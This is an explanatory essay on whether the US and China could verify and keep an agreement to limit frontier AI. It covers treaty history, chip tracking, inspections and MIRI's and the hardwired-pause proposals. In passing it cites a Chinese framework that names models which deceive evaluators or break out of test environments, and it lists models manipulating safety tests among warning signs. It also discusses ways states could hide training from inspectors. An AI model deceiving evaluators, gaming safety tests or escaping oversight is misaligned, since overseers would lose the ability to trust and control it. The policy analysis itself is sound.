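How much inspectors have to see depends on what a treaty bans. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on making nuclear bomb material with a ban on turning existing material into bombs. Making the material takes reactors or enrichment plants, which are large, few and slow. Turning it into bombs is a small, quick job that a country could do at many military bases and pass off as testing ordinary explosives. Inspectors would have to roam through those bases, where they would see many other things the country wants to keep secret.

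Coe and Vaynman's theory implies that if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Perfect inspectors would report cheating as soon as it began, so the other country would be no worse off than without an agreement. Aschenbrenner thought an AI treaty fanciful because the winner of the race would gain so much. Under the theory, a large gain makes an agreement harder because it requires stricter inspections, but does not by itself make one impossible.

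### Iraq, battleships and a missile sensor

Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. These cases are important because together the arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but that figure is not an estimate of how much spending the problem with inspections caused.

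Iraq had suspended its programmes for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The CIA had placed agents among earlier inspectors and reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting a coup. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons also guarded its president, Saddam Hussein, so anyone who inspected it properly would have learned how to reach him. The United States took his refusals as a sign that he still had the weapons, and in 2003 it invaded. Coe and Vaynman reject the common claim that Saddam wanted Iran to think he was still armed. They cite a study of captured recordings in which he and his officials discussed the danger inspections posed to the regime.

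Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, so spies and newspapers could keep count of them. Aircraft were harder to track because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have watched the factories, but Britain resisted inspections because they would also have revealed how few military supplies it had. The minister in charge of its navy worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard".

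The Cold War cases pair a failed proposal with a later, similar agreement, which makes them better evidence. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but a similar limit succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made missiles much easier to count. In the early 1980s the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere" for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it was unwilling to let Soviet inspectors into its own most sensitive factories. The 1987 treaty allowed narrower inspections. At one missile plant, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. But US-Soviet relations also improved between each failure and the later agreement, so better checking may not be the only reason the agreements succeeded.

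The Biological Weapons Convention fits Coe and Vaynman's theory, though they do not discuss it. A germ weapons plant can look like a vaccine plant, the treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union cheated.

### What makes a weapon easier to limit

Scharre and Lamberth compared attempts to restrict weapons from ancient times to the present. They argue that states want a limit when a weapon seems horrible compared with its military value. A limit is more likely to work if the line between what is allowed and forbidden is clear, if each side can see whether the others are complying, and if only a few countries have to take part. One can apply their main conditions to the three agreements like this:

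| | Gas, 1899 | Battleships, 1922 | Biological weapons, 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Unknown | High | Doubtful, but some hoped genetics would raise it |
| Horror | High, but few grasped it before 1915 | Low | High |
| Clear line | No, it covered only projectiles | Yes for battleships, with a gap for cruisers | Partly, because research remained legal |
| Easy to check | Use yes, preparations no | Yes | No |
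| Result | Failed within a year of war | Held until Japan left | Soviet Union cheated throughout |

The horror of a weapon explains little about whether these agreements held. The agreement on the least horrible weapon did best, and the one that covered germ weapons was violated most seriously. Military value does not predict the results well either, since battleships were worth more than germ weapons but the limits on them were violated less seriously. Ease of checking fits better, but it cannot explain Germany's gas attack at Ypres, which thousands of soldiers saw. Detection did not help because Germany was already fighting the countries that might have punished it, and they had no gas ready to use in reply. In the next war those countries did have gas, and Germany left its own in storage.

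Scharre and Lamberth also make fear of retaliation central to their account. They find that an agreement's legal status makes almost no difference to whether states keep it.

Scharre and Lamberth also found that complete bans usually last longer than rules about how to use a weapon. Early limits on submarines and bombers allowed attacks on some targets but not others, and armed forces ignored them once war made the distinctions inconvenient. Complicated limits can work in peacetime between two countries, as the nuclear treaties did. Negotiators writing rules for a new technology must also guess how it will develop. The Hague delegates wrote about projectiles because they did not foresee canisters. They therefore advise governments to ban a purpose, such as blinding soldiers permanently with lasers, instead of a technical design.

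### Do states give up only what they don't want?

Successful agreements may be weak evidence of what treaties can do, because states choose what to sign. Scharre and Lamberth concede that many successful bans cover weapons that were not very effective. The ban on blinding lasers still lets armies dazzle the enemy temporarily. Rules against putting weapons on the Moon and in Antarctica have held partly because few generals wanted weapons there. Bans on very useful weapons often failed completely. Popes condemned the crossbow in the twelfth century, but armies across Europe were using it by the end of that century.

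Japan did give up an effective weapon, but its restraint depended on having no rival. Its rulers let guns almost disappear for about 250 years after 1600, having defeated their rivals at home and facing no serious threat from abroad. In 1853 American warships arrived with guns that fired 64-pound shot, while Japan's old cannons fired shot of six to eight pounds.

States can also use a treaty to gain an advantage. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, found that the Nixon administration wanted the 1972 treaty on missile defences to give it an advantage as well as reduce the danger of war. Because compliance is hard to check, states also tend to limit only what they can already see and keep competing in everything else.

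The battleship treaty is the best evidence that governments sometimes give up weapons they still want. The United States scrapped unfinished ships that would have strengthened its fleet, and Britain accepted equality after generations with the world's strongest navy. The rush to build battleships in 1937 shows that governments still wanted them. Under the 1987 missile treaty, the Soviet Union likewise gave up modern missiles that could reach targets across Europe.

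The signatories of the 1922 treaty wanted to save money, as a sceptic might point out, but they could do so safely only if their rivals stopped building too. Treaties are useful when a country badly wants a weapon while its rival has one, but would prefer that neither did. The sceptic's objection is sound only for weapons that a country would have given up alone, as the United States did with germ weapons.

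Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants to preserve the existing order and its opponents want to overturn it. The United States and the Soviet Union signed nuclear treaties despite disagreeing about almost everything, which counts against this claim. But opposed aims do make agreements fragile. The treaty limiting battleships ended after Japan's government turned against the existing order in the 1930s.

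### What a limit between rivals needs

A technology is a good candidate for limits if each rival would rather nobody had it than everybody had it. This is hardest to judge when the technology is new. In 1915 uncertainty about gas encouraged both sides to try it, but by 1939 they had learned from experience that using it was not worth the retaliation.

The forbidden activity should also be slow, large and easy to tell apart from civilian work, so that each side can check it from outside or with inspectors who see little beyond that activity. The limit has to cover close substitutes, or competition will move to them, as naval competition moved from battleships to cruisers. The other parties must also be able to respond before a violator gains much. They can do this without trusting the violator's intentions, but they need a threat, such as rebuilding their own forces.

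A technology doesn't have to meet all these conditions perfectly for arms control to work. Small violations of the naval treaty went unpunished because a cruiser slightly over the weight limit could not decide a war. The more a country could gain by cheating before anyone noticed, the better the checking must be, and this gain is much harder to estimate for AI than it was for ships.

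## Could either side check that the other is keeping an AI agreement?

Satellites cannot count trained AI models as they could Soviet missile silos, because a model is a long list of numbers, called weights, that fits on a few disks. Verifying compliance with an AI agreement therefore has to start with the equipment and people needed to make a model. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the UN's scientific advisers, lists claims that one party might want another to prove, such as the size of a training run, the safety tests a developer applied and the uses of a finished model. Some are much easier to prove than others.

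### What leaves a trace?

Large training runs are the hardest thing to hide. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that training GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months. With their supporting equipment, 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips draw about 150 megawatts, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026). That is more than 100,000 American homes use on average. The chips can also be traced, because they are expensive and come from a few factories.

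A rival can see a public release, but not a model that a company uses only internally. Automated AI research is even harder to observe, because it runs on the same chips that answer customers' questions and looks much the same from outside. The evidence of safety practices is in test results, staff time and internal messages. Checking a limit on automated research or a safety standard therefore requires someone inside the company, while checks on chips or large training runs can begin from outside.

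*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides checking a hardware limit into three tasks: making sure every new chip goes to a monitored site, finding the chips that already exist, and making sure the monitored sites obey the rules. The paper compares eight proposals, including ones from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, RAND and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. Most offered more on monitoring known sites than on the other two tasks.

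### Following chips from the factory

Makers of frontier AI chips depend on a handful of suppliers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all the high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors could record each chip at these companies' factories and follow it through testing and packaging to a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work today, because governments could halt production at any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor. China makes some AI chips, so the inspectors would have to work in Chinese factories too.

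No such system exists. American export controls govern chip sales but do not verify where the chips end up. *5G CATS* (2026) describes two criminal cases that show this gap. In August 2025 prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two people with shipping Nvidia chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia for almost three years. In October 2026 the authorities arrested the owner of a Californian server business over an alleged $300 million of shipments by a similar route. In both cases investigators worked from shipping and payment records long after the chips had gone.

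Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, looked for checks on AI chips that could be running in about a year. These would confirm that a chip is where it should be, that its user is legitimate, or that nobody is using it for a prohibited purpose. They favour existing technology and help from private companies, because the US export control agency has few resources. They designed the checks to enforce American law, but think the same checks could also help monitor an international agreement.

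### Finding the chips already sold

Tracking new chips doesn't cover the millions that companies already own. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite pictures to identify sites that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China, and the rest belong to small owners or unknown ones.

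Epoch was looking only for large sites and had only public sources, so a government could find many more. Fithian points out that businesses buying $10 million of computer equipment tell the tax authorities, because they would otherwise lose a large deduction. Krueger (2026) says in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* that he and his co-authors believe governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of existing chips. That would require both governments to search their own countries honestly and to believe each other's results. Tax records would be little use to an American inspector if the Chinese state itself were hiding the chips.

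Each side can use satellites to check part of what the other declares. Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than ten megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, mainly because the cooling equipment is visible. Smaller ones are hard to tell from ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips would be the first part of verification to fail if dangerous training came to need less hardware. For similar reasons, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a MIRI report, recommends tracking chips instead of hoping to spot rogue data centres.

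A government might also hide a large site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* considers putting one on the seabed. Existing submarine cables carry several times the necessary power, and cooling would be easier than on land. The main difficulty would be repairs. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, the cluster suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. An underwater cluster would need constant maintenance by divers or robots, or a lot of spare equipment. Such a site could be built, but it would be a large project with many chances for discovery.

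### Going inside

Seven of the eight proposals include on-site inspectors. At first, the inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips, and tamper-proof cameras would watch the rooms between visits. Inspectors could also demand *challenge inspections* of undeclared sites. None of this requires new science, and Soviet and American inspectors did comparable work at missile plants for 13 years. Inspectors can use visits and cameras to count the chips at a site and check whether anyone has moved them, but not to determine what the chips are calculating.

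The simplest way to check compliance is to turn the chips off. MIRI's draft agreement requires chips to be powered off and continuously observed whenever inspectors can't be sure that nobody is using them for forbidden work. Koopmanschap and Barten also treat a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort. But companies make their money by running models for customers, so a government would much prefer an agreement that stopped new training and left existing services alone.

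### What is the cluster computing?

If an agreement allows some uses of a cluster and forbids others, inspectors need to know what the cluster is doing. They could read the code of the company running it and watch its screens, but they would then learn how to build the company's models and might be able to steal the weights. Researchers are therefore developing methods that would show whether the company is breaking the rules while revealing little else.

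One way to check an agreement is to rerun parts of the training that a developer has declared. The developer saves copies of the model at various points in training and gives inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of each one, which commits it to a particular history without revealing the model. Inspectors then pick stretches of training at random and repeat them on computers that both sides trust, to see whether the results match the developer's copies. If a developer falsified 5% of the stretches and inspectors reran 60, the chance of catching at least one false stretch would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. AI chips can give slightly different answers to the same calculation, so inspectors have to tell honest variation from fraud. Rerunning also cannot reveal work that a developer did on chips it never declared.

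Another method is to measure a chip's electricity use or network traffic from outside, since training and running a model tend to produce different patterns. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports five-second power recordings from an Nvidia H200, including 930 genuine samples and 680 adversarial ones designed to mislead a classifier. A test this small falls far short of showing that the method would work at a 100,000-chip site controlled by a hostile government.

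Governments could also require chips that report on their own use or stop working without a valid licence. Another proposal would limit how fast chips exchange data outside small authorised groups, which would hinder large training runs because they need chips to communicate constantly. Chips designed with such limits do not exist yet, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The same survey finds that cloud companies could now refuse service to unlicensed customers, but that would not restrain a state with its own data centres.

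The UK and US governments could not today buy a finished system for confirming that chips are only running AI models, not training them. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, current prototypes would probably not stop a determined developer from training, although stronger measures might delay it by at least a year.

### Inspectors and insiders

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments don't have to wait for these inventions. American and Chinese inspectors could work inside the other country's frontier AI companies, with broad physical access and permission to read staff messages and work logs. Inspectors who are there every day would have a good chance of noticing a large secret project, and could also check safety practices and compliance with limits on automated research. Amodei's embedded evaluators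 are a domestic version of this.

The drawback is that Chinese officials would read the internal messages of Anthropic and OpenAI, and American officials would read DeepSeek's. Each government would worry that the inspectors were also spies. The inspectors could watch only the companies they knew about, so a state could evade them by moving its best researchers to a secret military laboratory.

Employees might then reveal what inspectors missed. Five of the eight proposals, including those from Oxford and RAND, would protect whistleblowers. The defector who exposed the Soviet germ weapons programme shows that an insider can be very valuable but may come forward late. An authoritarian state can punish an informer's family, and an American company can sue the informer. Automation would also weaken this check, since a laboratory that used AI for most of its research would employ fewer people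 who might reveal a violation.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed proposal for a complete halt is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a full treaty text that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote for MIRI. They think the halt might have to last decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to every other country and be the first members of its executive council. Each would keep using its own intelligence services to verify compliance, so neither would have to rely only on the coalition's inspectors.

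The draft limits training by the total number of calculations in a run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP):

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is forbidden.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, it needs approval and monitoring.
- Below 10²² FLOP, it is free.

These limits are very low. Scher and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the maximum. If a chip sustains about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a run on the scale of GPT-6 Astra's takes more than 10²⁷ FLOP, over a thousand times the maximum. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one in the same way.

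Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a monitored site. On the same assumption about speed, 16 H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in a week and 10²⁴ in about two years, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would take years to break the main limit. The full text of the draft (2025) requires continuous checks at the monitored sites, including measurements of power, heat and network traffic.

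Better methods could still make small training runs dangerous, so the draft also restricts research. It would forbid work that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, such as some research on algorithms. This ban would be the hardest part of the agreement to check, because researchers can develop new ideas without a large facility. The main remedies are legal penalties, interviews, and monitoring of where AI researchers work. The draft's supporters can reply that testing an idea usually takes chips, which the other rules would make scarce.

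Scher explains in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that countries that broke the agreement would face measures ranging from sanctions to the destruction of their infrastructure. The coalition might credibly threaten to destroy a small country's data centres, but bombing American or Chinese ones would risk nuclear war. If the US or China broke the agreement, the actual penalty would therefore probably be the end of the agreement.

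Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposed system the United States would give up its lead, companies and financial markets would suffer, inspections might leak secrets, and new surveillance powers could help authoritarians. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable. They believe the system would be good enough to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it now, but that advances in AI could make it inadequate.

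### Chips that cannot train

Twenty-six researchers, including Fithian and Krueger, proposed a different method in October 2026. Their "hardwired" pause would stop the production of chips that can train new models and replace them with *inference-only* chips, which can run existing models but are impractical for training. Training adjusts a model's weights, and inference-only chips restrict the operations needed to do this. In one design, the weights are part of the chip's wiring, so nobody can change them.

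The start-up Taalas has already built such a chip for one small model. According to AI Central, the company claims it can ship a chip about two months after receiving a new model's weights, because only two of the roughly 100 layers of metal wiring have to change. Few customers currently want a chip tied to one model, since a better model soon appears, but a pause would remove that objection.

The pause would last about ten years and begin with an agreement between Washington and Beijing. Factories would stop making training chips immediately but would need time to produce enough of the new kind. Until then, inspectors would have to register existing chips and verify that nobody was using them to train AI. As the new chips arrived, owners would retire the old ones. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday add that a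 few internationally governed sites could keep training chips for openly declared research.

The plan depends on the same few suppliers as chip tracking. ASML's most advanced machines ship in containers spread over 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and they need mirrors that only the German firm Zeiss makes. China can build the next-best kind of lithography machine, but still buys some components abroad. Fithian thinks it would be very hard for either country to build a secret supply chain while the other's intelligence services were looking for one.

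Once the old chips are gone, inspectors would only have to check which kind of chip a cluster contains, much as the sensor at a Soviet missile plant distinguished banned missiles from permitted ones. They would no longer have to work out what the cluster is calculating. This is the plan's great advantage over MIRI's, but it comes only at the end of the transition. During the first years, the hardwired pause depends on the same imperfect tools, which Fithian says "are still being developed".

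In the meantime, a cruder rule might help. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that a government could order companies to use all their compute to serve customers. Inspectors would still have to confirm that companies complied, but a rule without exceptions is easier to check than one that allows some training.

### How many hidden chips are too many?

The two plans need very different standards of detection. This table assumes that each hidden chip sustains 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, that chips lose no efficiency when working together, and that GPT-6 Astra took five months to train on 100,000 similar chips.

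| Hidden chips | Time to reach MIRI's 10²⁴ limit | Time to repeat the GPT-6 Astra run |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 2,600 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 42 years |
| 20,000 | 14 hours | 25 months |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 5 months |

If Krueger is right that governments could find 99.9% of the world's 20.2 million chips, about 20,000 would stay hidden. Those chips could break MIRI's limit in less than a day, but they would need two years to repeat a training run whose result the cheater already has. The hardwired pause can therefore tolerate a much less complete count. If governments found only 95%, about a million chips would stay hidden, and neither plan would be safe if one country controlled most of those chips.

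MIRI chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, so a violation would not necessarily bring anyone close to superintelligence. But if inspectors can't rule out violations, they will have trouble reassuring either government, even if most violations would be harmless.

### What would wear the checks down?

Software progress threatens both plans because it reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability. If it continues at MIRI's high estimate, that compute falls 16- to 64-fold in a year. After a year at that rate, a hidden cluster of 20,000 chips could match the GPT-6 Astra run in less than two months. Progress would probably slow during a pause, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. Eichengreen and his co-authors accept that the length of their pause depends on how fast software improves.

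Developers are also learning to train a model across many distant sites, each too small for a satellite to identify. Start-ups have trained models of up to ten billion parameters (adjustable weights) over ordinary internet connections, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The Llama 3 model that Meta trained on 16,384 chips had about 40 times as many parameters. Spreading the training across sites does not reduce the number of chips a cheater needs, so it is a better way to evade satellites than to evade a good chip census.

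No census can solve the problem of copied models. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that inspectors cannot prove a company has deleted every copy of a model. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), once a dangerous model exists, limits on training matter less and governments have to watch who runs it, even though running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Both arguments favour reaching an agreement before such a model exists, although that is when governments have the least proof that they need an agreement.

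Limits on training may also miss some progress. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* describes how inference is becoming central to better performance, because a model can often solve harder problems if it has more computing power while it works. Under the hardwired pause, companies could still run approved models for longer or in larger teams, which might make their products considerably more capable without any further training.

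Delay is also a problem because, if computing power keeps growing during a pause, a country that starts cheating later needs less time to catch up. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a country six months behind a leader that has stopped. If the country cheats from the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up, because it had been getting 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months even while development is frozen. A country that starts cheating two years into the pause therefore has 16 times as much computing power and needs only 5.7 months.

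The victim of cheating has less and less time to respond, so the checks must become stricter and more expensive. In Gan's main example, they stop being worth their cost after 18.9 months. The agreement could last 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, but would fail from the start if monitoring cost twice as much. Gan invented the payoffs for illustration, so the exact figures mean little. But the shrinking time to respond is still a problem for Plan A, an AI Futures Project scenario in which the two countries pause for five years. Halting the production of training chips would remove the growth that causes this problem.

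### An arms control "dead zone"

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, collects chapters by specialists who broadly agree that traditional arms control is a poor fit for AI. In their chapter, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear weapons depend on distinctive plants with few other uses, but military and civilian AI are often the same software on the same chips. To confirm that a rival had no forbidden military AI, inspectors would have to look through much of its economy and armed forces. Vaynman's work with Andrew Coe explains how inspections can endanger the side that admits them.

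Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" that makes military systems distinguishable from civilian ones, for example with watermarks or separate hardware. Companies that met the standard could sell to governments at a premium, and those that refused might lose access to large markets.

Vaynman and Volpe's objection is strongest against limits on how countries use AI and weaker against a limit on frontier training, which forbids a huge industrial process whatever the model is for. Inspectors would still enter data centres that also serve armies and banks, so secrets would still be at risk. The hardwired pause partly addresses this risk by following Vaynman and Volpe's advice to make the permitted activity visibly different from the forbidden one.

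### Which agreements could governments check now?

| Agreement | Readiness of the checks | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Build no more very large data centres | Ready, mostly by satellite | Small or well-hidden sites |
| Power off declared clusters | Ready, with inspectors on site | Undeclared clusters |
| Stop frontier training but keep running models | Ready only with very intrusive inspection; discreet methods need years | Training disguised as ordinary use |
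| Make only inference-only chips | Factory checks are feasible soon; replacing old chips takes years | Old training chips |
| Forbid training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs a nearly complete chip census | A few hundred hidden chips |
| Limit automated research or set safety standards | Partly ready, with people inside the companies | Secret laboratories |

Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, which wrote an AI risk assessment for the US government, would dispute the optimistic entries. He expects a disaster to make Trump ask Xi for a halt, but told Shapira in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the United States lacks the technology to verify with confidence that China has stopped. According to AI Frontiers, human inspectors would be enough. They disagree mainly about hidden projects, because inspectors could detect a large violation at a known laboratory but could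 not prove that no secret laboratories exist.

The size of the violation matters more than either side's general confidence. Training a frontier model now takes hundreds of megawatts and 100,000 chips, which would be hard to hide from two competent intelligence services for half a year. The fourth premise is therefore too strong if it means that nobody could detect cheating on any AI agreement. It holds for limits on small training runs or research ideas, and may come to hold for frontier training if that gets much cheaper. Governments would also have to start early, because several of the methods that MIRI's researchers recommend need years of development before inspectors could rely on them.

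## What would make both governments sign an AI agreement and keep it?

Even if inspectors could catch every violation, an AI agreement would fail unless each government preferred keeping it to racing. The government that is ahead and the one that is behind will judge the same limit differently, and each may doubt that the other takes the danger seriously.

### Why either side might refuse

The country that is ahead wants a limit that preserves its lead, while the country that is behind wants one that lets it catch up, so terms that appeal to one put off the other. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* describes this problem from China's side. A slowdown that bound both countries would preserve the United States' lead. China is also adding electricity generation much faster than the United States, so it would be accepting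 a limit just as that advantage began to matter.

Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, thinks a narrow deal is possible. In *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), he recalls telling a Chinese counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow took more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build up nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Americans who cite Cold War arms control to reassure Chinese officials may be making them more wary.

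In a March 2026 essay, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, gave invented odds that help show why belief in the danger matters. Suppose a government sees a 50% chance of human extinction if it rushes to build superintelligence alone, a 60% chance if its rival builds it first, and a 10% chance if neither rushes. Extinction scores 0, and survival in a world led by one's own country scores 1. Let v be the value of surviving in a world led by the rival, and suppose mutual restraint leads to a world halfway between the two, worth (1 + v)/2.

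Rushing alone is then worth 0.5, and mutual restraint is worth 0.9 × (1 + v)/2. Restraint is better if v is above about 0.11. The race is then a trust dilemma again, and even a government that would hate a world led by its rival should hold back if the rival does.

A government that doubts the danger has less reason to hold back. If it puts the risk at 5% when anyone rushes and 1% when nobody does, restraint is better only if v is above about 0.92, meaning it hardly cares who leads. Otherwise, it would keep racing even if it trusted its rival completely. Carlsmith warns that such a government might not want an agreement at all.

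Each side has reason to distrust the other. At the first official AI talks, in Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The Chinese government has seen an American president dismiss a slowdown that America's leading developers asked for.

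There is some evidence of shared concern. Version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework names models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments. But the analyst Poe Zhao points out in *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* (The Indian Express) that this guidance does not give outside evaluators the right to follow a model's training. A visitor to Beijing told The Wire China that a university president advising China's annual political meetings on AI seemed to take safety seriously. The visitor also saw the same race dynamic on both sides.

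### Threatening the follower's supplies

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. It therefore says the United States should be ready to threaten "trade throttling", which means restricting the supplies China needs for the race, to win a slowdown by both countries. The threat is meant to make China compare the deal with a race in which it has fewer resources, rather than with the present race.

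The threat works only if Beijing believes that Washington would carry it out if China refused and drop it if China agreed, and there are reasons to doubt both.

China depends on American chips, but it has avoided buying Nvidia's H200s and can retaliate. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* that Washington must be careful because Beijing can restrict exports of rare earths, which are used in missiles and drones. American data centres also use many Chinese components. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* recounts that President Trump started a trade war in 2025 and backed down after China retaliated.

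Washington would also find it hard to promise to stop. In November 2026 it issued a rule against overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule followed a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and an alleged Chinese spy, and was unrelated to any offer on safety. Amodei wants chip controls to continue alongside any cooperation. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, describes American policy as split between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them strictly. Doing both is difficult because a restriction that will stay in place whatever China does gives China no reason to sign.

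The United States could also offer to ease its export controls in return for Chinese commitments, a "chips for safety" deal that the Carnegie Endowment discusses. This would counter the charge that safety is a pretext for containment, but if the agreement collapsed, China would keep the chips it had received. A threat of throttling could persuade Beijing to negotiate. But unless China could see a way out of second place, the threat would mostly confirm what the Chinese press already says about American motives.

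### Sharing discoveries with a rival that stays out

Stafford and Trager propose a reward that might enforce itself. Their model has a leader and a follower, each with a stock of discoveries in ordinary AI. Research sometimes produces another discovery and sometimes an accident that harms both countries. At some unknown point, a discovery will turn out to be transformative AI, which brings the winner a lasting benefit and the loser a lasting cost. The bargain works as follows:

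1. The follower stops its own research.
2. Each time the leader discovers something new, it gives the follower one of its older discoveries, so the gap between them stays the same.
3. If the leader stops sharing or the follower resumes research, the deal ends and both go back to competing.

The leader is then sure to reach transformative AI first. The follower receives a growing stock of technology without paying for research, and avoids the leader's mistakes because the leader tests the technology before sharing it. Both countries suffer fewer accidents because only one is experimenting.

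An agreement to share can hold in cases where payments would fail. If the leader paid the follower to stay out of the race, its lead would grow until the follower could no longer compete, and the leader would then have no reason to keep paying. The follower can foresee this and would start racing before that point. The leader would foresee that and stop paying even earlier, and this reasoning would repeat until the deal collapsed. Sharing keeps the gap constant, which preserves the follower's ability to punish a broken promise. This makes the leader's promise a credible commitment, meaning that others can rely on it because the leader would lose more than it gained by breaking it.

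Whether the bargain holds depends on how far behind the follower is. In one numerical example, it holds only if the follower is exactly two discoveries behind. A follower one discovery behind would rather try to overtake, and a leader three or more ahead feels safe enough to stop sharing. When Stafford and Trager made losing the race less harmful, the bargain failed at every gap, because the leader had less reason to appease a competitor. High stakes, which people usually blame for races, can therefore help a deal hold.

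They also found that the bargain can survive without full verification. In one version of the model, the leader can't see whether the follower is doing secret research. The follower may still comply if transformative AI is far off or accidents are very damaging, since research costs money and an accident would reveal the secret work. In another version, the follower can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader instead hands over one at fixed intervals. In each version, only one side is unable to monitor the other, and the bargain holds only for some parameter values.

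One historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a ban that offered other countries nothing in return. Several of those countries could have built a bomb within years, and they insisted on access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could now make nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Sharing this technology was risky, since some studies find that countries receiving civilian help became more likely to seek weapons, although joining the treaty made them less likely to start a weapons programme.

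The bargain has serious weaknesses as a plan for China. China would have to leave transformative AI to its rival and accept the permanent second place that Salib thinks Beijing will refuse. It already copies many older American discoveries, so the United States would have to offer something else, such as chips or a share in the most advanced systems. The deal also removes one competitor without slowing the leader or reducing the danger that the leader will lose control of the system it is building. The bargain seems better suited to countries well behind both powers.

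### Agreeing when to brake

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026) proposes that the two governments negotiate when to slow down rather than how fast AI should move in general. Wagman used to lead Israel's authority against money laundering and terrorist financing. She thinks Washington and Beijing will not soon agree on privacy, censorship or military AI, but that neither gains from a system that escapes control or helps someone make a biological weapon.

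Wagman's agreement would list early warning signs, which could include a rapid rise in the share of AI research done by AI alone, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate safety tests, and unusual jumps in computing power. When the signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than the safeguards against it, specified kinds of development would slow or stop before anyone reached that capability. Wagman accepts that verification will never be perfect, and aims to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that complying is the better choice.

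This design partly solves the problem of belief. A government that doubts the danger can expect to give up little by agreeing, because it thinks the signs will never appear. The follower also does not have to accept a ceiling today. Several of Wagman's signs resemble dangers already listed in China's own framework.

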